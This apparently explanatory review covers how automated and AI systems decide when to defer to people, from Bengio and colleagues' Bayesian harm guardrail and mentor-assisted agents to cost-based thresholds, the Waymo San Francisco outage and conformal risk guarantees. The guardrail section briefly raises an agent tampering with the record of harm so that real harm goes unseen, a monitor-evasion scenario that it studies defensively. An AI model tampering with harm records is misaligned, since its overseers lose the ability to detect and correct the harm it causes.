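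Let *w* be the initial probability of the true world-model, and let *c* be the ratio of the no-reward model's initial probability to *w*. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − *β*)/(*cw*). If *c* and *w* are both 0.01, *β* must be 0.999999 for this bound to be 1%.

A strong advantage is that designers do not have to describe the disaster they fear. But the theorem also applies to harmless and beneficial new events, so a very pessimistic agent may avoid those too. The agent's list of possible worlds must include the true one, and the calculation is intractable unless the list is very simple. The results on reward and deferral hold only in the limit, so they give no estimate of how many times the agent will need help.

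### A guardrail with two settings

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning to design a guardrail, a separate check that rejects an agent's action if it might be too dangerous. Several theories of the world may fit the data while predicting different chances of harm. Averaging their predictions can hide a danger if the true theory is in the minority.

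The guardrail therefore ranks the theories by probability. It keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its harm estimate is the highest prediction among the theories it keeps, and it rejects the action if this estimate exceeds a threshold *C*. Here is an example with four theories:

| Theory | Probability | Fraction of running total | Predicted chance of harm |
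|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With *α* at 0.2, the guardrail keeps two theories and its estimate is 0.02. With *α* at 0.1, it keeps three and the estimate is 0.30. With *α* at 0.04, it keeps all four and the estimate is 0.90. The ordinary average is 0.086. If *C* is 0.1, the action passes under the average and with *α* at 0.2, but not with *α* at 0.1 or 0.04.

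Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* is less than *δ* times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate. If the four theories started out equally likely and *δ* is 10%, *α* must be below 0.025, so the guardrail has to use the estimate of 0.90.

The guardrail was tested in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards. An option exploded and ended the game if it gave a reward above a set amount, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. The test consisted of 10,000 games of at most 25 choices each.

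With *α* close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. It usually underestimated the harm from actions that had a 50% chance of exploding. With *α* close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths but little reward. At intermediate settings, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the ordinary average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with *δ* at 10% would need an *α* below about 0.0001, which is a very strict setting.

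The choice of *C* also matters because risks accumulate. Even a guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many deaths when *C* was 0.1. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 actions is 93%. At 1% per action, it is still 22%.

When the guardrail rejected every action, the game ended. The agent had nobody to ask, so it gained no new information by being cautious. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce this overcaution. Another open problem is that real harm and recorded harm look identical in the data as long as the recording works. With a small enough *α*, the guardrail considers both the theory of real harm and the theory of recorded harm. It can then reject the first attempt to tamper with the record if the theory of real harm treats tampering as harmful.

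### Asking when far from familiar states

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts with an agent that knows nothing about its environment. Suppose one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to none. The agent can't find out which is which without risking all future reward, so it needs outside help.

Their main assumption is that advice carries over between similar states. If the agent is in one state and copies what the mentor did in another, the resulting loss of safety or reward is at most a constant times the distance between the two states. The agent must measure this distance perfectly and know a suitably limited set of policies that includes the mentor's.

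At each step, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent finds the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If this state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks for help and takes the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random in familiar states, but uses those answers only to improve the learning algorithm and still takes its own action. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, it uses separate rules for asking to stay safe and asking to learn.

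Over *T* steps, the number of questions and the reward lost relative to the mentor each grow no faster than about *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both therefore become negligible per step, but extremely slowly if *n* is large, because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space. Ignoring constant factors, over a million steps the system could ask questions on up to 3% of steps if *n* is 1 and 53% if *n* is 10. With ten dimensions, this limit would not fall to 1% until 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and suggest that initial training data could improve them.

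The need to measure distance perfectly is also a serious limitation. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut proposes a research agenda based on the view that deployed systems will inevitably meet situations unlike their training, and should detect them and act cautiously. In his example, a coffee-making robot that has only seen clear worktops finds a vase in its way. Its training gives it no way to tell whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so it should ask for help.

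The agenda also reports how hard such situations are to detect. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his collaborators let the agent hand over to an expert for the rest of the level, and compared several triggers for the handover with asking for help at random at the start.

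Ensemble disagreement and a dedicated detector of unfamiliar inputs did no better than random asking. The two best triggers were a low top probability for the agent's next action and a fixed chance of asking at every step. The fixed chance probably worked because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so is more likely to ask at some point. Plaut points out that this works only if the wrong goal is harmless. If running to the wall killed the agent, help would often come too late.

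### When the answer is missing or wrong

A fallback does not always reveal the right answer. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies a setting in which the learner receives the label only if it makes a prediction. A voice assistant that says it did not understand, for instance, gets no feedback on whether its best guess was right. The learner chooses among several experts, each of which combines a classifier with a rule for abstaining. If it predicts, it can compute the loss of every expert, but if it abstains, it can compute the loss only for the experts that also abstained.

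This missing information can bias the learner's estimates. The learner sees how a bold expert performs only on inputs where the learner itself made a prediction. If it abstains on the hard inputs, the bold expert will look more accurate than it is. Cortes and colleagues designed methods that avoid this problem. With *K* experts and a loss of *c* for each abstention, the total loss of one method after *T* rounds exceeds the best expert's by at most √(2(*c*² + 1) *T* log *K*) on average. For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and *c* = 0.2, that is about 219, or 0.02 per round. But this total adds errors and abstentions together, and the learner has to risk errors to get labels, so fallback and exploration again conflict.

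Plaut's agenda describes a 2026 result with Sarah Liaw for cases where those errors could be very harmful. Their agent can either follow its trained policy or take a safe action that gives zero reward and no information. The method assumes that the agent has access to each situation's distance from its training, that the policy earns a positive reward on fully familiar inputs, and that rewards change only gradually with distance. The agent therefore tries its policy on situations near the familiar ones, where any loss must be small, and stops where the evidence shows that the policy does harm. It always abstains further out, even though the policy might have worked there. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the reward it loses per step relative to the best possible choices becomes negligible.

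Wrong answers can do more damage than missing ones. If the user absent-mindedly answers "move" when the tidying robot asks about the glasses, the robot permanently rules out the true hypothesis. After asking about the medicines and papers, it will leave the keys where they are and move the glasses without asking again. Averaging many answers protects against occasional mistakes, but not against a mentor who is consistently wrong.

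Plaut and colleagues allow for an imperfect mentor by measuring the agent against the mentor, so an agent that crashes as often as its mentor meets their standard. Cohen and Hutter's safety result similarly excludes disasters that the mentor causes. Their agent can improve on a mentor who is merely inefficient. If the mentor picks between two actions by tossing a coin and one action yields twice the reward, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Plaut and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy, in which an agent approaches the best possible reward if its mentor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one.

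Safety therefore depends on the mentor being safe, which none of these agents can check because they have only the mentor's answers. The systems described earlier that learn to defer from fixed data can estimate how often the expert is wrong, because their data includes the correct labels as well as the expert's answers.

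## Choosing a threshold from costs and the capacity of the fallback

A system that can hand cases to an expert still needs a rule for when to do so. In exploration, a ranking is usually enough. The active learning test on handwritten digits, for instance, used the 100 highest-scoring images in each round, regardless of how high the scores were. An exploration bonus needs no threshold either. But a deployed system usually has to act on each input before it sees the next, so it can't rank them and has to compare each score with a fixed threshold.

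A learner that sees examples one at a time and must decide immediately whether to pay for a label also needs a threshold. A clinic that reads a day's mammograms together can instead rank them and give the most uncertain ones to its radiologists.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs 100, a fallback costs 5 and a correct action costs nothing. If the chance of error is *p*, acting costs 100*p* on average, so the system should act if *p* is below 5% and fall back if it is higher. In general, the cut-off is the cost of a fallback divided by the cost of an error, which is Chow's rule for a fallback with a fixed cost. For a classifier with calibrated probabilities, a 5% cut-off means a threshold of 0.95 on the top probability, whether the uncertainty comes from randomness or lack of knowledge.

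The rule changes if the fallback can also be wrong. If a reviewer errs on 2% of cases, the expected cost of a review is 7 (5 for the reviewer's time and 2 for errors), so the cut-off rises to 7%.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer errs equally often on every kind of case. Konuk, Welch and colleagues report in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that doctors, like the model, make more errors on cases where the model is less certain. If the model errs on 12% of a group of cases and the reviewer on 9%, handing one over costs 14 and acting on it costs 12, so the system should act, even though 12% is well above the 7% cut-off. With these costs, a handover is worthwhile only if the model's error rate on that kind of case exceeds the reviewer's by more than five percentage points.

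Errors can also differ in cost. Suppose a missed cancer costs 100, an unnecessary recall for more tests costs 20, and a review by a radiologist who is always right costs 5:

| Probability of cancer | Cost of clearing | Cost of recalling | Cost of review | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 19.4 | 5 | Clear |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 5 | Review |
| 80% | 80 | 4 | 5 | Recall |

These costs lead to two thresholds, as in the German screening software. The system should clear the patient if the probability is below 5%, recall her if it is above 75%, and ask for a review in between. The costs also make the top probability a poor trigger score. It is 90% in the second row and 80% in the third, but only the second of these cases needs a review.

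### When the probabilities or costs are in doubt

Squaring all of a model's probabilities leaves its risk-coverage curve unchanged, as shown earlier, but it would make Chow's rule unreliable, because the rule compares the probabilities with a fixed number. If a model estimates a 3% chance of error on inputs where it is wrong 8% of the time, the system will act at an average cost of 8 when it could have fallen back at a cost of 5. An underconfident model makes the system fall back too often.

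Engineers can recalibrate the model. They can also try many thresholds on held-out cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost, which only requires the score to rank inputs well. Judging how far to trust that threshold on new inputs requires statistical analysis.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the cut-off, which limits how much disputes about costs matter. If a fallback costs 5 and estimates of the cost of an error range from 50 to 500, the dispute affects only inputs whose chance of error is between 1% and 10%. People who cannot agree on costs can also work backwards from a proposed threshold. A threshold of 0.99 on the top probability is right only if an error is 100 times as bad as a fallback, and they may find it easier to judge that ratio than to put a price on an injury.

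A harder problem is that different people may bear the two costs. When a driverless car stops to ask for help, its operator pays for the remote staff, but the stopped car delays other road users. An operator that counted only its own costs would set the cut-off too low, so its cars would stop too readily.

### Fitting coverage to the staff available

The alternative is to set the threshold based on how many cases people can review. If a clinic has 1,000 cases a day and its doctors can review 100, the threshold is the uncertainty score that 10% of recent cases exceed, which gives a coverage of 90%. This method doesn't require knowing the costs or having calibrated probabilities.

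The two methods conflict when the number of doubtful cases doesn't match the number of reviews. For the reviewer who errs on 2% of cases, the cut-off was 7%. On a busy day, 200 cases might exceed it, but the clinic can review only the 100 most likely to be wrong. If the next case has a 12% chance of error, reviewing it would save a net 5, which is a reason to hire more reviewers. On a quiet day, only 40 cases might exceed the cut-off, but a fixed coverage of 90% would still send 100 to the reviewer. Sending the extra 60 may be reasonable if the reviewer is on duty anyway, since their time adds no cost. Even so, any case with a chance of error below 2% is safer left to the model.

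Konuk and colleagues found this effect in tests on 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with about 14 doctors assessing each examination. They measured the errors of the model and the doctors together, instead of selective risk. Selective risk ignores what happens to the cases handed over, so it can make handing over nearly everything look best. On the joint measure, there was an optimal share of cases to refer to doctors, and referring more made the results worse.

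On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the joint systems had an F1 score about 4% higher than either doctors or the model alone, while using 75% less of the doctors' time. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of positive diagnoses that were right. On images from familiar hospitals and machines, the best coverage was 60% for one method of estimating uncertainty and 95% for another. Konuk and colleagues identified the best coverage from the test results, so a hospital that had to choose it in advance should expect a smaller gain.

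#### A threshold set by clinical aims

A hospital may find it easier to state targets than costs. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for medical images that uses targets to set its threshold. An error predictor estimates the chance that an ensemble is wrong. The hospital chooses a target accuracy for the cases the system answers and a target share of cases to hand over. The software then picks the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of any shortfall in accuracy, the distance from the target share, and the calibration error.

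Nguyen Hong and colleagues aimed for 99% accuracy with 5% of cases handed over. With ensembles of five networks, four of their tests gave these results:

| Task | Accuracy on answered cases | Share handed over |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 on chest X-rays | 99.75% | 4.29% |
| Brain tumours | 100% | 2.76% |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 95.37% | 7.41% |
| Bleeding on head CT scans | 92.86% | 6.67% |

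The system met both aims on the X-rays and missed both on the two bleeding tasks. The last row is weak evidence either way, because its percentages are consistent with a test on 30 images in which the system handed over two and got two of the other 28 wrong.

When a model is not good enough to meet both aims, the weights determine which aim takes priority. With equal weights, once the 5% target has been reached, handing over three more cases in every 100 to gain one percentage point of accuracy makes the sum worse. If the weight on accuracy were tripled, the same change would leave the sum unchanged. The weights play the same role as costs in Chow's rule, so a hospital that sets them is implicitly assigning a cost to errors, even if it hasn't thought about costs.

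### When failures are rare

Accurate detectors can produce mostly false alarms if the failures they look for are rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is a failure, and a detector raises an alarm on 95% of failures and on 1% of normal cases. A million decisions would divide like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal cases | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
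| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or about one in 106. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes 505 hours, or more than five hours for each failure found.

Whether the detector is worth using depends on the costs. If each fallback costs 5 and always works, responding to every alarm costs 50,470. If each failure costs 100, ignoring the detector would cost only 10,000, so it would be better not to use it. If each failure costs 1,000, ignoring the detector would cost 100,000, while using it would cost 55,470, including the five failures it misses. The detector breaks even when a failure costs about 531.

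A second check on the alarms can remove many of the false ones. If it were as accurate as the first detector and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Nearly half of the alarms would then be right, but the system would miss five more failures. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

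#### How reviewers respond

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers treat the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, but experiments suggest they don't. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for target objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

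If reviewers missed 30% of the true alarms in the example above, the system would stop about 67 failures in 100 instead of 95. A more sensitive trigger could therefore make the fallback less accurate, because more of the cases sent to reviewers would be normal. The reviewer's 2% error rate in the earlier calculation should be measured at the threshold the system will use, with the same mix of cases. Both experiments took place in laboratories, though, and trained staff may do better.

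Reviewers can also trust the software too much. Radiologist Manisha Bahl and her colleagues tested a system that sorts its readings of mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and prompts radiologists to rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that radiologists found over 90% of cancers with this system, compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without assistance. The system did not significantly change the share of healthy women correctly cleared. Bahl said larger studies with more readers were needed.

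A fallback can fail on a single request even when the trigger works, as happened with a driverless car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car, operated by Google's sister company Waymo, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker the question of whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The board had not determined the cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

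### The San Francisco power cut

A threshold that suits the available staff on an average day can send them too many requests when many systems encounter the same problem at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the reply.

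Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these, and staff or emergency workers had to move it after the rest. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and some were due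 to ordinary traffic.

The delays also affected other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. Suspending passenger service did not immediately clear the cars from the streets, and reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

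Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He said the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. City records give his criticism some support. At about 2:20 p.m., more than three hours before the suspension, firefighters had to move a Waymo car blocking the way to the burning substation. One blocked street would not have shown that a backlog was coming, but the surge in requests at 5 p.m. did.

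Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that the power outage was not too unusual to plan for. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

#### An invented staffing calculation

An example with invented figures shows how a queue like this can form. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes one minute to answer, so the workers can answer 1,200 an hour. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour, which keeps the workers busy two thirds of the time, and most cars get a quick answer.

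During a power cut, each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 2,400 requests an hour, but the workers can handle only 1,200. The queue grows until about 400 cars are standing still, because the other 400 send only as many requests as the workers can handle. Each car then waits 20 minutes for every 20 minutes it drives.

Half of the fleet is now waiting and blocking traffic. If the operator withdrew 400 cars early on, almost as many would be moving as before and few would be waiting. Doubling the staff would also nearly clear the queue, but an operator can rarely do that within an hour. The operator could also change the threshold so that cars request help half as often.

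Chow's rule supports the third option. A 20-minute fallback costs more than a one-minute one, so the cut-off should rise as the queue grows. But raising it, unlike withdrawing cars, would make the cars take more risks in unusual conditions, when their estimates of the chance of error are least reliable.

The real queue may have behaved worse than this simple model. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow longer than a staff shortage would explain. He also noted that some of the cars were blocking each other, so particular cars may have had to be freed first.

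Outsiders cannot do the calculation with real figures because they don't know the rate of requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene.

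#### What changed afterwards

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for spikes in requests about dark signals, so that it could respond sooner. It could also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Marking blackouts is better than just raising the threshold if the extra context makes the cars' decisions more accurate, but Waymo did not publish figures on whether it does. At a city hearing in March, the company apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems. It declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

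New state rules deal more with the consequences of such a failure than with its cause. The rules, approved on 28 April (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*), require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can also electronically order driverless cars out of an emergency zone (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). San Francisco had asked for more, including emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size.

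In May, the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and in August the commission's staff approved an expansion of the service. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) made no finding about the outage. San Diego's transit agency had cited the outage in a protest against the expansion, but the staff replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, also contained no findings or orders about the outage, though it left the wider proceeding open. In November, the Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) attributes the ban to recent incidents.

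## Choosing a threshold from calibration data, and what is guaranteed

Costs and staffing determine how many errors and fallbacks are acceptable. To check whether a threshold will stay within those limits on new inputs, engineers test it on a calibration set of held-out cases with known answers. Because the test counts actual errors, the threshold can have a statistical guarantee even if the trigger score is not a calibrated probability.

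### Counting errors among the accepted cases

Suppose a system answers 300 calibration cases at some threshold and gets them all right. If its selective risk were 1%, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. An engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%. Supporting a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and supporting 1% with one error takes 473 cases. Only cases the system answers count, so at 50% coverage, getting 300 answered cases requires 600 labelled ones.

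In general, if the system makes *e* errors on *n* accepted cases, the upper bound *b* on its risk is the solution of

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *e*) C(*n*, *j*) *bʲ* (1 − *b*)^(*n*−*j*) = *δ*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The left side is the probability of seeing *e* errors or fewer if the true risk is *b*.

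This calculation assumes that the engineer chose the threshold before looking at the labels. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best will sometimes pick one that did well by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that accounts for trying several thresholds. It sorts the calibration cases by score and tries a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target risk, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 cases take 13 steps. To keep the guarantee valid across all the steps, the procedure divides *δ* equally among them.

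They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 6.5% of images wrong when it answered all of them. With a target risk of 1%, a *δ* of 0.001 and about 5,000 calibration images, the chosen threshold had an error bound of 0.99%. On fresh images, the classifier answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% of them. The test error was below the bound at all six targets.

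The proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but the search picks the next one after seeing the labels. Dividing *δ* by 13 is still enough if the true risk falls steadily as the threshold becomes stricter, because only one path through the search can then lead to accepting an unsafe threshold. The proof does not cover scores for which the risk rises and falls.

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) avoid the problem by listing the candidate thresholds beforehand. They test the hypothesis that each threshold's risk is above the target, and keep the thresholds for which they reject it. The simplest way to allow for many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides *δ* by the number of thresholds. The table gives the number of accepted cases, all answered correctly, that a threshold needs to support a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence overall.

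| Thresholds tested | Chance of error allowed per test | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 0.05 | 299 |
| 13, in a binary search | 0.0038 | 554 |
| 1,001, with Bonferroni | 0.00005 | 986 |

Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this problem. The engineer orders the thresholds from most to least promising, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. The 5% doesn't have to be divided among the tests, because testing ends if the first unsafe threshold fails, so the procedure can go wrong only by passing that threshold. The engineer must choose the order without using the calibration labels, and should not start with the strictest threshold, because it may accept only ten cases and a threshold must accept at least 299 to pass a test for 1%.

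The same problem arises when an operator recomputes a bound every week and waits for a good result. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) addresses it with a bound on selective risk that stays valid however often the operator checks it.

None of these bounds guarantees that the system will answer a large share of inputs. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) observes that the methods it reviews maximise or report coverage but do not guarantee it together with selective risk.

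### A threshold from ranks

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking the calibration scores. Its guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this requirement, but the guarantee no longer holds if the new case comes from a changed environment.

For *n* calibration scores and a level *α*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 99 scores and a level of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new case brings the total to 100 scores, and its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10%. A level of 1% requires at least 99 calibration scores, and 0.1% requires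 at least 999, because with fewer, *k* would be larger than *n*.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the 10% is an average over both new cases and possible calibration sets. A team has only one calibration set, so the true rate for its threshold typically differs from 10%, by about three percentage points with 99 scores and about one with 999. The binomial bound is stronger in this respect because it applies to the team's actual threshold, apart from the stated chance *δ* of being wrong.

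### False alarms and missed failures

The guarantee a conformal threshold provides depends on which cases supplied the scores. Suppose engineers record the highest uncertainty score in each of 99 successful robot runs. If they set a fixed threshold at the 90th smallest of these scores, a run that would have succeeded has at most a 10% chance of triggering a fallback, so the threshold limits false alarms. Other methods let the threshold vary during a run.

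The guarantee does not limit missed failures, because the calculation used only successful runs. Stopping 10% of runs at random would satisfy the same guarantee, but would catch only 10% of the runs that were going to fail.

Engineers often have to calibrate on successes alone, because failures are rare and can be expensive to produce. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that need no failure data. Such monitors may detect many failures, but engineers can measure how many only by testing on actual failures.

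In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice, while a learned model predicted the chance of a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only a camera put the chance below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused spills, so a threshold of 20% would have missed them. The camera could not show whether the bottle was full, and a model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

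The rank rule can limit missed failures if the calibration scores come from failures. With 99 failed runs, the engineers would set the threshold just below the 10th smallest score. A new failure then has at most a 10% chance of scoring too low to trigger a fallback, but the rule does not limit false alarms.

To limit both false alarms and missed failures, engineers need scores from both successful and failed runs. If the 90th smallest score among the successes is 0.4 and the 10th smallest among the failures is 0.6, any threshold between them meets both limits. If the first number is larger than the second, engineers can't show from these data that any threshold meets both limits, so they need a better score or looser limits. Failures are harder to collect than successes. If 1% of runs fail, collecting 99 failures takes about 9,900 runs. Engineers can stage failures instead, but the guarantee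 then covers only failures like the staged ones.

*Learn then Test* gives an example of the same imbalance. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 8,000 CIFAR-10 images to calibrate a detector of unfamiliar images so that, with 90% confidence, it would reject at most 5% of familiar ones. It then detected over 99% of 10,000 ImageNet images. The 5% limit is guaranteed at that confidence level for all images like those used in calibration, but the detection rate was measured on only one unfamiliar collection and could be much lower on another.

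Medical imaging is a more favourable case, because hospitals can supply many labelled examples of what the model must not miss. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 images with known polyps to calibrate a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They aimed to miss no more than 10% of a polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits therefore exceeded 10%, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the average.

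### Average guarantees for accepted cases

The polyp experiment used conformal risk control, which extends the rank rule to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The engineer picks the least cautious threshold for which

(total loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. The proof starts from a threshold chosen using all *n* + 1 cases, so that their average loss is at most *α*. The new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is also at most *α*. The threshold the engineer actually uses is at least as cautious, and more caution cannot increase the loss.

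One suitable loss for fallback is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration cases and a level of 1%, the engineer can use the loosest threshold at which the system makes no more than nine errors on those cases. This limits errors as a share of all inputs, including those on which the system fell back. If the system answers only 20% of inputs, an error rate of 1% across all inputs means that 5% of its answers are wrong.

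Selective risk doesn't fit the rule, because a stricter threshold can raise it, as it did in the earlier example with ten inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control can fail by almost any amount when the loss can rise in this way. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a general repair, which replaces each loss with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This doesn't help with selective risk, which is low when right answers outnumber wrong ones. The repair stops right answers from offsetting wrong ones, so no threshold would pass.

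Two more recent methods deal with selective risk directly. Both use the fact that selective risk is at or below *α* exactly when the average of a score is at or below zero. The score is 1 − *α* for each wrong answer, −*α* for each right answer and 0 for each fallback.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) showed that the guarantee for such losses depends on stability, which is how much the results change when one case is removed from the calibration set. An engineer can estimate this change and lower the target error rate by the same amount. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy on the answered images was just under 90% without the correction and just over 90% with it. *Learn then Test* was more cautious, as expected from its stronger guarantee. However, the correction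 is estimated from resampled data, and Angelopoulos has not proved that the estimate is reliable, leaving that to future work.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, proposed a simpler rule without a correction for stability. It picks the loosest threshold for which (errors + 1) / (accepted cases) is at most *α*. For a target risk of 1%, 100 accepted cases without an error are enough, compared with 299 for the binomial bound. They also applied the rule to a pair of models, where the first passes uncertain questions to the second and the system abstains if both are uncertain. They gave a proof that the rule keeps the average error among accepted answers at or below the target.

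That claim turned out to be false. In November 2026, Wang, Ye and colleagues, a group that included three of the same researchers, published a counterexample in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. They calculated exactly how the rule behaves with 25 calibration cases from an invented distribution and a target of 20%, and found an error rate of about 20.8% among accepted cases. The rule can exceed its target because it picks the loosest threshold that passes, and sometimes that threshold passed by luck.

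The replacement rule starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and loosens it by only a limited number of calibration cases. This restores the guarantee but can greatly reduce coverage. On multiple-choice questions with a 20% target, the language model Qwen2.5-32B answered 77.5% of questions under the new rule and almost all of them under the old one. On open quiz questions, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.4% under the new rule, down from 34.7% under the old one.

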